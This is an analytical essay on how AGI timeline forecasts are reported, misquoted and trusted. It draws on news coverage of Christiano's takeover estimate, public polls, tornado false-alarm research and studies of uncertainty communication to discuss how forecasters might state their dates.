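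Four days later, *Futurism* published a version that cited *Gizmodo*. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) attributed Shlegeris's words to Christiano and put them in a headline that ended "in One Year". He placed the quotation between two real ones from the lecture, so all three read as one speech. He also wrote that the coin toss applied to "the next year or so", when Christiano had said three years. The next day, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал rewrote *Futurism*'s story as *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026), whose headline translates as "OpenAI board member says that within a year we may end up enslaved or dead". The site introduced the 20% as Christiano's more specific estimate of the risk.

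The first rewrite attributed one man's estimate to another, and the second repeated the mistake. Anyone who compared either rewrite with the *Gizmodo* article would have noticed, because Dellinger named Shlegeris immediately before quoting him.

Other writers kept the caveats. *The Next Web*'s headline for its report on the podcast, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), included both a probability and a period. "About 10%" is a little firmer than what Christiano said, which was that the risk was "more like" 10% than 1%. The midpoint between 1% and 10% in ratio terms is about 3%, so even his September estimate of 4% would fit that description. His estimate had probably risen since then, because he described new evidence that had changed his view, but his wording doesn't show by how much. EconoTimes' headline, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover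 Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), included a probability, a period and a condition.

| Article | Period in headline | Probability in headline | Condition in headline | Condition in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, 11 November | None | No | No | No |
| Dellinger, 12 November | None | No | No | Yes |
| Wells, 12 November | None | No | No | Yes |
| Field, 14 November | 3 years | No | No | No |
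| Wilkins, 16 November | 1 year (wrong) | No | No | Yes |
| 24 Канал, 17 November | 1 year (wrong) | No | No | Yes |
| Constantin, 17 November | 1 year | Yes | No | Yes |
| EconoTimes, 18 November | 3 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the eight articles include a condition in the text, but only one includes it in the headline. These eight are not a random sample, so the proportions may not be typical. Here, most of the caveats were lost between the article and the headline, and the worst errors came from rewriting, whereas in the health research much of the exaggeration was already in the press release.

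Christiano's phrasing also mattered. He opened the lecture with a time period but no probability, and Field quoted that sentence. The two headlines with probabilities both appeared after the podcast, where he gave a figure when asked directly about the risk. Patel titled the episode "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", but his introduction in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) included the one-in-three chance and the assumption that nobody slows down. Bloggers who followed the subject could keep the caveats without giving any numbers. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, told his readers that Christiano considered the timing highly uncertain and that the danger depended on whether people acted.

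### What a date can do for the people who publish it

Limited space and hurried rewriting explain how caveats disappear, but not why so many people publish dates. Sociologists who study expectations treat a forecast as something people use, whether or not it comes true. Someone who promises a technology can attract investors, recruits and political support. Those who have committed money or careers then have a reason to repeat the promise, and their rivals have a reason to join in case it comes true. In the 1990s, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how expectations guide the development of technology, and the chip industry was using its roadmap in much this way at the time.

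*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this approach to AGI. Ordinary hype is short-lived. Its promoters persuade investors that an opportunity is about to close, money arrives quickly, and disappointment often follows. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at an undefined point in the distant future. Nobody can check such a promise yet, so it can keep attracting attention and investment for much longer.

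On this view, AGI's promoters benefit from uncertainty about when it will arrive, what it is, what people would use it for and what it would be worth. Belsunces Gonçalves draws on van Lente's later finding that a technology with vague uses appeals to more kinds of people and recovers more easily from disappointment than one with a narrow purpose. If a company promises a new kind of insulin by 2028, anyone can check whether it has delivered, but a company that promises AGI can change the definition, point to partial success or move the date. Venture capitalists can accept this uncertainty because their business is to back companies that make no profit yet but might grow enormously.

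The argument fits Nathan Benaich's undefined "AGI 2027" better than it fits precise, near dates. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones, publishes median dates for them, grades its own predictions and lists its mistakes. Someone trying to keep a promise uncheckable would be unlikely to do this. A defender of the theory could reply that near dates help promoters by creating urgency and distant ones help by avoiding tests, but then any date would fit the theory and dates would be no evidence for it. Belsunces Gonçalves interprets statements and documents from leading figures in AGI and does not test whether investors would have behaved differently if the dates had been later or clearer. By 2026 investors could also judge OpenAI and Anthropic by their sales.

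Another objection is that many people who predict early dates are warning about AI, not selling it. Belsunces Gonçalves connects the promotion of AGI with a political programme that treats regulation as obsolete, but Christiano wants more control over AI companies, including the one whose board he sits on. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months or more. The AI Futures Project also wants to delay superintelligence, which people selling AI would be unlikely to ask for.

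Warnings can also benefit the people who make them. Dellinger points out that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for non-profits that need donations, and that urgency helps with fundraising. A warning about a company's product can even advertise it, because an AI that might overthrow a government must be very capable. These motives could affect which dates people publish and how prominently, just as commercial motives can. They don't show that Christiano exaggerated his estimate. In his September footnote, he gave a modest 4% and warned about precision, which would have been poor material for fundraising.

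The word "hype" also implies that the promises are inflated, and recent results have weakened the case for that. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI had no clear definition and was not technically feasible. The definition is still disputed, but most forecasts of AI's abilities, except those by company leaders, have since proved too low. Fast progress on tests and theorems means that a forecast can attract money and still be too cautious, though it does not establish when AGI will arrive.

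AI companies' predicted dates are now close enough that missing them could embarrass the companies. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might have the capabilities to automate AI research fully within 18 months, or by about early 2028. If it doesn't, people will notice, but the company could point to the word "might" and say it never promised anything.

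## What do published dates do to public expectations and trust?

A missed date can damage a forecaster only if people remember it and had expected something to happen. Polls show that Americans worry about AI and distrust the people who run AI companies, but it is much less clear from polls when the public thinks AGI will arrive.

### When the public expects AGI

Some of the earliest dates come from Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. After reading short descriptions of the terms, 49% said that expert-level AI would arrive within two years, and the same share said that superhuman AI would arrive within five. (The institute calls the first group a majority, which it narrowly isn't.)

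Company leaders were naming similar dates at the time. Gizmodo quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic as expecting AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that AGI would probably come before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. Other surveys make it doubtful that people had picked up these dates from the news.

The surveys asked about different milestones. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a January 2019 report and much older than the others, asked Americans how likely it was that machines would soon do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. The polling company Public First asked Americans in two successive years about AI with human-level intelligence. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked people in Sweden about a harder milestone, computers or robots that could do every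 type of job as well as humans. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public on its LEAP panel about an easier one, AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours.

| Survey | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | Better than a typical person at almost all economic tasks | Median 54% chance by 2028 |
| Public First | Human-level intelligence | 55% expect it by the end of the 2030s |
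| *When Will AI Transform Society?* | Every type of job | Many expect it to take more than 20 years |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Expert-level AI | 49% expect it within two years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | Median 2037 |

Some of these differences come from definitions. The Swedish question includes physical work, which should make the date later. But an AI that matches experts ought to be able to finish a day's programming, so the last two rows are hard to reconcile. Half of one American sample expected expert-level AI by about 2027, while the typical member of another expected the easier milestone ten years later. The gap may be partly because the second group answers forecasting questions regularly, while the first answered once, after reading a campaign group's descriptions.

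Many people probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when a pollster asks. In a poll that Android Central covered, 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control, so at least 24% must have said both. Few people who had thought much about the question would hold both views, though they don't strictly contradict each other.

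There is little sign that published dates have a strong effect on public expectations. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT and seven before *AI 2027*, Americans already gave slightly better than even odds of very capable machines within ten years. Public First's figure was 56% one year and 55% the next. LEAP's panelists have twice rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts. The public's rose by 0.07, even though newspapers reported in those months that the *AI 2027* forecasters had pushed back their predicted date for catastrophe.

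These surveys make it unlikely that the dates published in the past few years created the public's belief that AGI could come soon. But a headline may well affect the people who read it. An average can stay the same while individuals change their views in opposite directions, and none of the surveys compared people who had seen a particular date with people who hadn't.

### Who acts on the dates

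Dates could still matter a great deal if they influenced a few powerful people. JD Vance read *AI 2027* and discussed it with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. *AI 2027* was a warning from people who want to slow AI down, but Vance came away thinking at least as much about the race with China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by October 2026 leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because, like Vance, he worried that China might gain an advantage.

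The clearest case of an official adopting the industry's dates is a May 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She told a conference on the EU's budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. When critics asked for the evidence, the Commission cited statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, among other material. Scientists protested that von der Leyen had treated marketing as a forecast.

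Their complaint about the evidence was fair, though her predicted date has proved more accurate than they expected. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Kahn reported, and it would be odd to deny that a system that can do this "approaches" human reasoning. But the phrase is vague enough that she could have claimed success for a much smaller achievement.

Companies also give dates directly to governments. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. It used this forecast to argue for tighter controls on chip exports and for much more electricity for AI. The extra electricity would help Anthropic build such systems.

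None of this proves that a date changed a decision, since politicians often cite whatever supports a policy they already favor. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have used forecasts too little. One reason is that an official can't tell from a forecast of, say, a 20% chance whether any available policy would raise or lower that chance.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People who act on a forecast can change whether it comes true, an effect Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer, while pessimistic ones may delay it by discouraging investment or making people complacent. They cite as a precedent the chip industry's roadmap, which Gordon Moore said had made his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so both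 groups may make the same mistakes and then reinforce them.

They list "regulatory urgency" as one way optimistic forecasts may speed AI up. Such urgency could just as easily slow AI down, and they seem to accept this later when they say that forecasts may provoke regulation with unintended effects. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the audience. A forecast of 2027 may lead investors to buy more chips and legislators to vote for a pause.

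A sound forecast could look wrong if governments respond to it by slowing AI development. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows development, and a 10% chance if governments do. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown is always half the probability a respected forecaster publishes, because a more alarming number provokes more action. If she publishes 60%, which was accurate before people reacted to it, the chance of a slowdown becomes 30%, and the chance of AGI falls to 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

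The only number she could publish that would stay correct is 48%. The chance of a slowdown would then be 24%, and the chance of AGI would be 0.76 × 60% plus 0.24 × 10%, which is 48%. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that election polls also have a figure that will still be correct after voters react to it, as long as a small change in the published figure never causes a sudden jump in the vote. To find that figure, a pollster has to know how voters will react, and an AI forecaster would have to know the same about governments. But a government might well do nothing until some threshold and then act all at once, in which case Simon's condition would not hold.

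The Year 2000 computer problem is the best-known example of a warning that people acted on and later dismissed. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided the experts had exaggerated.

Sceptics reasonably pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the United States and Britain and also had few problems. But those countries had benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired, and some depended less on computers. Some systems that nobody had repaired properly did fail. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.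 The warning was therefore correct. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, but the small number of failures on New Year's Day could not show how much.

Engineers could test Y2K warnings by setting a computer's clock forward to 2000, which gave them proof that unrepaired machines would fail. AI forecasters have no equivalent test. If governments slow AI down and 2027 passes without AGI, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the slowdown. The best available check will be whether AI was progressing as forecast before governments stepped in.

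### What a missed date should do to trust

If there is no slowdown and the predicted date passes without AGI, how much this should count against the forecaster depends on how confident she was. It should count more against someone who gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 than against someone who gave it a 30% chance.

| Outcome | Probability the 30% forecaster gave it | Probability the 90% forecaster gave it | Squared errors | Evidence favors |
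|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI does not arrive | 70% | 10% | 0.09 and 0.81 | The 30% forecaster, by 7 to 1 |
| AGI arrives | 30% | 90% | 0.49 and 0.01 | The 90% forecaster, by 3 to 1 |

Each ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. A reader who initially thought the two equally credible should put a 7 in 8 chance on the first having the better model of AI if AGI doesn't arrive, and a 3 in 4 chance on the second having it if AGI does. Forecasts can also be scored by squared error, which counts arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0, subtracts the forecast probability and squares the result. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

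Forecasters can be compared with someone who always says 50% by looking at the probability each gave to what actually happened. If AGI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, a cautious forecaster who gave it a 30% chance beats the 50% guess by 1.4 to 1, while a confident one who gave it 90% loses by 5 to 1. If it does arrive, the cautious forecaster loses by about 1.7 to 1 and the confident one wins by 1.8 to 1. The confident forecaster's miss is the only one of these four results that is more than weak evidence, and it should lower trust considerably.

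If a newspaper reports both forecasts as "AGI by 2027", its readers can't work this out. They will judge the two equally harshly if the date passes, even though one deserves more criticism than the other.

A missed date should also reduce trust in the forecaster's other claims to the extent that they rest on the same judgment. Someone who was 90% sure of a 2027 arrival and was wrong has shown overconfidence about the speed of AI, so her next date deserves less weight. But her claim that a very capable AI would be hard to control may rest on experiments that are open to scrutiny, and the missed date doesn't affect their quality. Most people can't assess those experiments themselves, so they have to judge the claim partly by the person making it, and her forecasting record is one of the few things about her that they can check.

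Mowshowitz thinks that past failed predictions are unimportant and that what matters is what happens next. He is right about the danger itself, which doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting record, but his view is poor advice for a reader who must decide which of several disagreeing experts to believe.

In late 2025, some prominent forecasters postponed their predicted dates. Sarma and colleagues describe this as a healthy sign because it shows people responding to evidence. But frequent large revisions also show that the earlier dates were less certain than they sounded, so the revisions should count against anyone who stated those dates with confidence.

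### What false alarms do in practice

The best evidence on whether people actually react to misses in this measured way comes from weather warnings. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area during the warning. Forecasters have long feared that these false alarms teach people to ignore warnings.

For years, most research found that false alarms did not make people less likely to heed later warnings. Studies of hurricanes and floods, for example, suggested that people who had fled for nothing would usually flee again. But Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, those in areas with more false alarms killed and injured more people. An increase of one standard deviation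 in an area's false-alarm ratio, roughly the difference between a typical area and a fairly bad one, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they did when they heard a warning, which Simmons and Sutter could not observe from casualty counts. Between 2008 and 2010, their team telephoned households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. By their estimate, a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of acting by about 18%. For example, if 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would.

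In the same interviews, residents had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of these places more than half of all warnings were false. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict residents' ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the ratings did not predict whether people took shelter. People who trusted their local forecasters tended to think false alarms were rarer.

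So people seemed to respond to false alarms without noticing them, which is possible but strange. Another explanation is that the counties differed in some way the researchers didn't measure. The 804 interviews contain at most 17 different false-alarm ratios, one for each event, so a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

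When asked what a false alarm was, about 41% of respondents described an honest forecast that didn't come true, such as a funnel cloud that never reached the ground. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them spoke of forecasters lying. If people judge AI dates the same way, a forecaster's apparent honesty may matter as much as her accuracy, and people may disagree about whether a missed date was bad luck or fraud.

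An experiment can rule out differences between counties. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, students played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised them each night. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how readily it recommended salting, so the share of its recommendations that were false alarms ranged from 53% to 68%. Some students also saw the probability of freezing.

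The students' trust rose as false alarms fell, from an average of 2.3 on a six-point scale for the most cautious adviser to 2.8 for the most reluctant one, even though the most reluctant adviser failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 nights that froze. They followed that adviser no more than the most cautious one, and followed the two in between most closely. People's stated trust in advice can therefore differ from how closely they follow it.

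Showing the probability worked better than cutting false alarms. Among students whose adviser gave the economically best advice, those who saw the chance of frost made better decisions, followed the advice more often and had somewhat higher trust. Making the adviser warn of frost slightly less often had no clear effect. The comparison was not quite fair, because this change reduced false alarms only from 64% to 60%. A larger cut might have done more, but the adviser would also have missed more frosts.

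InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reproduces a press release saying that "the public" is more likely to trust warnings with probabilities, but the researchers analysed results from 354 students playing a game for small prizes. In an earlier experiment with the same game, students who began with a run of poor forecasts did not recover their trust when the forecasts improved. This suggests that a field whose boldest predictions came first may struggle to regain trust with better forecasts.

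False alarms can also lead a whole community to stop responding to warnings. In Carnation, Washington, a town below a dam, evacuation sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. The mayor told Nautilus that he still drives to the evacuation site each time, but nobody else comes.

### Why forecasters can't simply wait until they are sure

A forecaster can avoid false alarms by issuing warnings only when she is more confident, but then she will miss more real events. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent, and it began to pay more attention to false alarms. By 2015, the share of its tornado warnings that were false had fallen from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes it warned of had also fallen, from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers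 are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Some of the missed storms were too weak to do much harm, but this still looks like a bad trade, and Simmons and Sutter's figures suggest that replacing one kind of error with the other saves no lives.

Missed events also reduce trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to less willingness to respond to future warnings. The evidence for the second link is weaker than evidence from real behavior would be, because the researchers asked people what they would do in an imagined tornado.

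Since about 2021, AI forecasters have more often predicted events too late than too early. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 were as confidently wrong as someone who gives AGI a 97.7% chance of arriving next year would be if it didn't arrive. If the public punished only false alarms, it would push forecasters towards late dates, which are no safer than early ones if people use them to decide how soon to prepare.

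Tornado warnings are an imperfect guide to AGI predictions. An Oklahoma resident may hear many warnings and learn from experience, whereas AGI can arrive only once. Tornado warnings also come from one official agency, while AI dates come from hundreds of people who disagree. If the public judges each forecaster separately, a missed date from Elon Musk should not reduce trust in Daniel Kokotajlo, but if it judges "AI experts" as a group, the least careful of them can reduce trust in them all.

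### The funding cuts of the 1970s

AI's history offers some evidence on that last point. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises. British funding then shrank until only a few universities still did much AI research.

Lighthill based part of his case on missed predictions. He noted that researchers who had entered the field in the 1950s and 1960s had not come close to fulfilling their hopes. Scientists had also written to him with new predictions, including machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He advised comparing such claims with the record of earlier ones, and his doubt about the 2000 date proved correct. This was a deliberate form of the cry-wolf effect, since he used old misses to discount forecasts that had not yet come due.

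But Lighthill's main technical argument was that methods which worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively, which would have been a serious criticism even if nobody had made predictions. He also spared the work he thought useful, on industrial automation and on the brain, and was hardest on the general-purpose robots meant to connect the two. The council had commissioned the report partly because researchers at Edinburgh, Britain's largest AI centre, were quarrelling among themselves.

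American cuts had a different origin. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose, which hurt basic research in many fields. The department's research agency then began to demand practical results. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that his colleagues had promised the agency too much, and that they promised even more in their next proposal because they felt unable to promise less.

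Meeting a target on time didn't guarantee funding either. In 1971 the agency set five-year targets for computers that understand speech, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. A system called Harpy met them on time in 1976, but the agency still declined to pay for the planned next stage. A missed date better explains an earlier funding cut. In 1954, after a demonstration of machine translation from Russian, one of its organisers said the technology might be ready for important uses in three to five years. Twelve years later a government committee found that machines were still slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding stopped.

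Missed predictions therefore contributed to the cuts, but there is no good reason to think they were the main cause in either country. Where they did contribute, they also hurt people who had made no such predictions. In the 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, and those in Britain lost support along with the optimists.

### Trust in today's forecasters

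The company leaders who give the boldest dates for AI's arrival already have little public trust to lose. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. Independent researchers could lose more trust by missing a date, because they have more to begin with. When the Future of Life Institute asked whom people would trust most for guidance on AI safety, researchers at universities and non-profits did much better than companies.

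The polls can't show how much of the distrust missed dates caused, because people have many other reasons to dislike AI companies, including fear for their jobs. Past misses also don't seem to have made Americans complacent. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and in October Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. A decade of missed dates for driverless vehicles doesn't seem to have reassured Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota they interviewed, who can picture driverless trucks running on his local interstate day and night.

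Neither these polls nor the weather studies test what a missed date does to trust in an AI forecaster. Researchers would have to ask the same people how much they trust named forecasters, both before and after a well-known date, and record whether they had heard the date with or without its probability. The end of 2027 would be a good date to use.

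## How should forecasters state their timelines?

Psychologists have measured how people react to a number stated with its uncertainty, and their results can help forecasters decide how to state their timelines. Forecasters don't write the headlines about their forecasts, but they do choose the information that headline writers work from.

### Six ways to state the same forecast

The invented forecaster of early 2025 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 30% by the end of 2027, 55% by the end of 2029, 63% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2040. The table shows six ways to state this forecast. The last column is a guess based on what happened to Kokotajlo's and Christiano's forecasts.

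| Form | What she would publish | What a headline writer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| One year | "AGI in 2027" | All of it |
| Median with a range | "Even odds by mid-2029, and a 50% chance that it comes between late 2027 and mid-2036" | "AGI by 2029" |
| Full distribution | A probability for every year | "2027 is most likely year for AGI" |
| Named scenario | A story in which AGI arrives in 2027 | The year, as if she had predicted it |
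| Conditional date | "If AGI comes by 2040, even odds that it comes by late 2028" | "AGI by 2028" |
| Milestone with no date | "AGI will follow soon after AI can run month-long projects alone" | "AGI soon", or no story at all |

The same beliefs could therefore reach the public as 2027, 2028 or 2029, or with no date.

A single year reaches readers intact only because the forecaster has already left out the rest of her forecast. If she names 2027 but thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in another year or never, she will probably look wrong.

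A median with a range tells readers much more, but her range is awkward to state. Forecasters often give an 80% range, which runs from the date by which they see a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they see a 90% chance. Her 10% date is the end of 2026, but she puts 15% on "later or never", so her 90% date is somewhere after 2040, if it exists. She has to use a narrower range, as in the table, or say how much probability lies beyond the end of it.

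The full distribution is the best form for scoring because it gives a probability for every year. But it is also easy to misquote, since a reporter can find a number in it to support almost any story.

Conditional forecasts are worth making for people who can affect the outcome, even though headlines tend to drop the conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. A forecaster should give a probability for each choice, such as 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, so that a minister can see what her decision might change.

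A milestone with no date can't be missed, so it can't be scored either.

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by giving two dated probabilities, such as 30% by the end of 2027 and 63% by the end of 2030. Each is short enough for a headline, and anyone can score them separately. A reporter who quotes only the first still tells readers that AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2027.

### Does a range cost trust?

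Experts and journalists often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five tests of this concern: four online experiments with 4,249 people and one experiment on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report it came from.

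| What people saw | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, while the vague warning reduced trust in the number by one point. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number, but by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague warning. The range's effect on trust in the source was close to zero.

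Adding only the word "estimated" to a number had no effect on how certain it seemed to people, so the word is useless as a caveat. In the third experiment, a range lowered trust in the number unless it came with a central figure, which is a reason to give a median as well as a range. Prior opinions didn't change this pattern, since people hostile to immigration reacted to a range in the same way as others, even though they trusted migration figures less.

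In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions in October 2019. The article reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and some readers saw a version that added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those readers noticed that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did.

All these numbers described the present, and people may react differently to a forecast. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) first repeated the basic test with 10,519 people in 12 countries and got similar results. They then asked 2,309 people in Britain about deaths from COVID-19 in May 2020. About half read a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week, in some cases with a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust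 in the number or in the people who produced it, but a vague warning again reduced trust in the number.

That is encouraging, though not all the evidence agrees. Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which people who saw a forecast of deaths given as a range said they trusted scientists in general less. In their own studies, no way of expressing uncertainty made people trust a number or its source more.

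A forecast of next week's deaths also differs greatly from a forecast of AGI. In one of the 2020 experiments, doubling the width of the range made little difference, but most readers couldn't tell whether a range of 142,000 unemployed people was wide or narrow. Readers know how long nine years is, and some might see a range from 2027 to 2036 as an admission of ignorance.

These studies also measured trust before anyone knew whether the number was right. A probability should help most afterwards, when the forecast seems wrong. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggested that forecasts with a range might seem more correct, because the weather would often fall inside it. The next year, Joslyn and LeClerc published three experiments using the road-salting game that they later used to study false alarms. People who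 saw the uncertainty along with the forecast temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than people who saw only the temperature. Less accurate forecasts made people who saw only the temperature reluctant to act on them, and seeing the uncertainty reduced this effect. However, the players had many nights in the game to learn what the probabilities meant, and AGI forecasters can't give their readers that practice.

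### What readers hear in "likely"

Many forecasters use words instead of numbers, often because a number seems too precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also uses words, but defines them as probability ranges. In its reports, "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

Most readers don't interpret the panel's terms as it intended. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, tested the panel's sentences on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, adds that people's meanings for different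 terms overlap heavily. Giving readers the table of official definitions helped only slightly.

Printing the numbers beside the word every time works better. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to do this, and to narrow the range when the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

AI forecasters also use probability words that readers interpret differently. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. A reader who knows the climate panel's table would take "likely" to mean at least 66%, while Budescu's results suggest that many others would take it to mean something closer to 50%. For top-expert-dominating AI the group gave 35–65%, which is also imprecise, but readers can see how wide the range is.

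After the misreporting of January 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's correction suggested that the project adopt a standard vocabulary of probability words. Evidence from climate reports suggests that this would do little good without numbers. *Verbal probabilities* notes that people's interpretations of such words also depend on how severe the outcome is, which makes the words especially risky in forecasts of catastrophe. Readers may take "unlikely" to mean a different probability for human extinction than for a delayed product.

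### Is a vivid date worth the risk?

The best argument for a vivid, dated scenario is that readers can say which step they think is wrong. Lifland told AXRP that many people had warned of an AI takeover without working out what one would look like. Critics challenged specific steps in *AI 2027*, and some found real faults in the model behind its dates, which the group then corrected. But Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, given how many had read this one.

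He also thinks a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. The scenario's huge audience is some evidence for this, though it doesn't show how much the year contributed to that reach. Lifland credits much of it to Scott Alexander's rewriting.

Lifland acknowledges that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. He and his co-authors had to choose a particular set of goals for their fictional AI, and he recalls giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But leaving out everything improbable would also be a mistake. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, yet a writer who always picks the likelier outcome for each month will never include one. Lifland suspects that the story should have contained more surprises.

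A dated scenario can also earn credibility. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the following five years. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got it all right, then immediately acknowledged exceptions. For example, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. Because the post gave dates, Alexander could say how far off they were. The post's success is one reason people took the next scenario, *AI 2027*, seriously.

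The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* was a mistake. In his view, its authors were trading credibility they would need when 2027 came for immediate attention, and other people who warn about AI would lose credibility too. He has long objected to researchers swapping timelines, which he compares to swapping astrological signs, and he thinks saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of things that are wrong.

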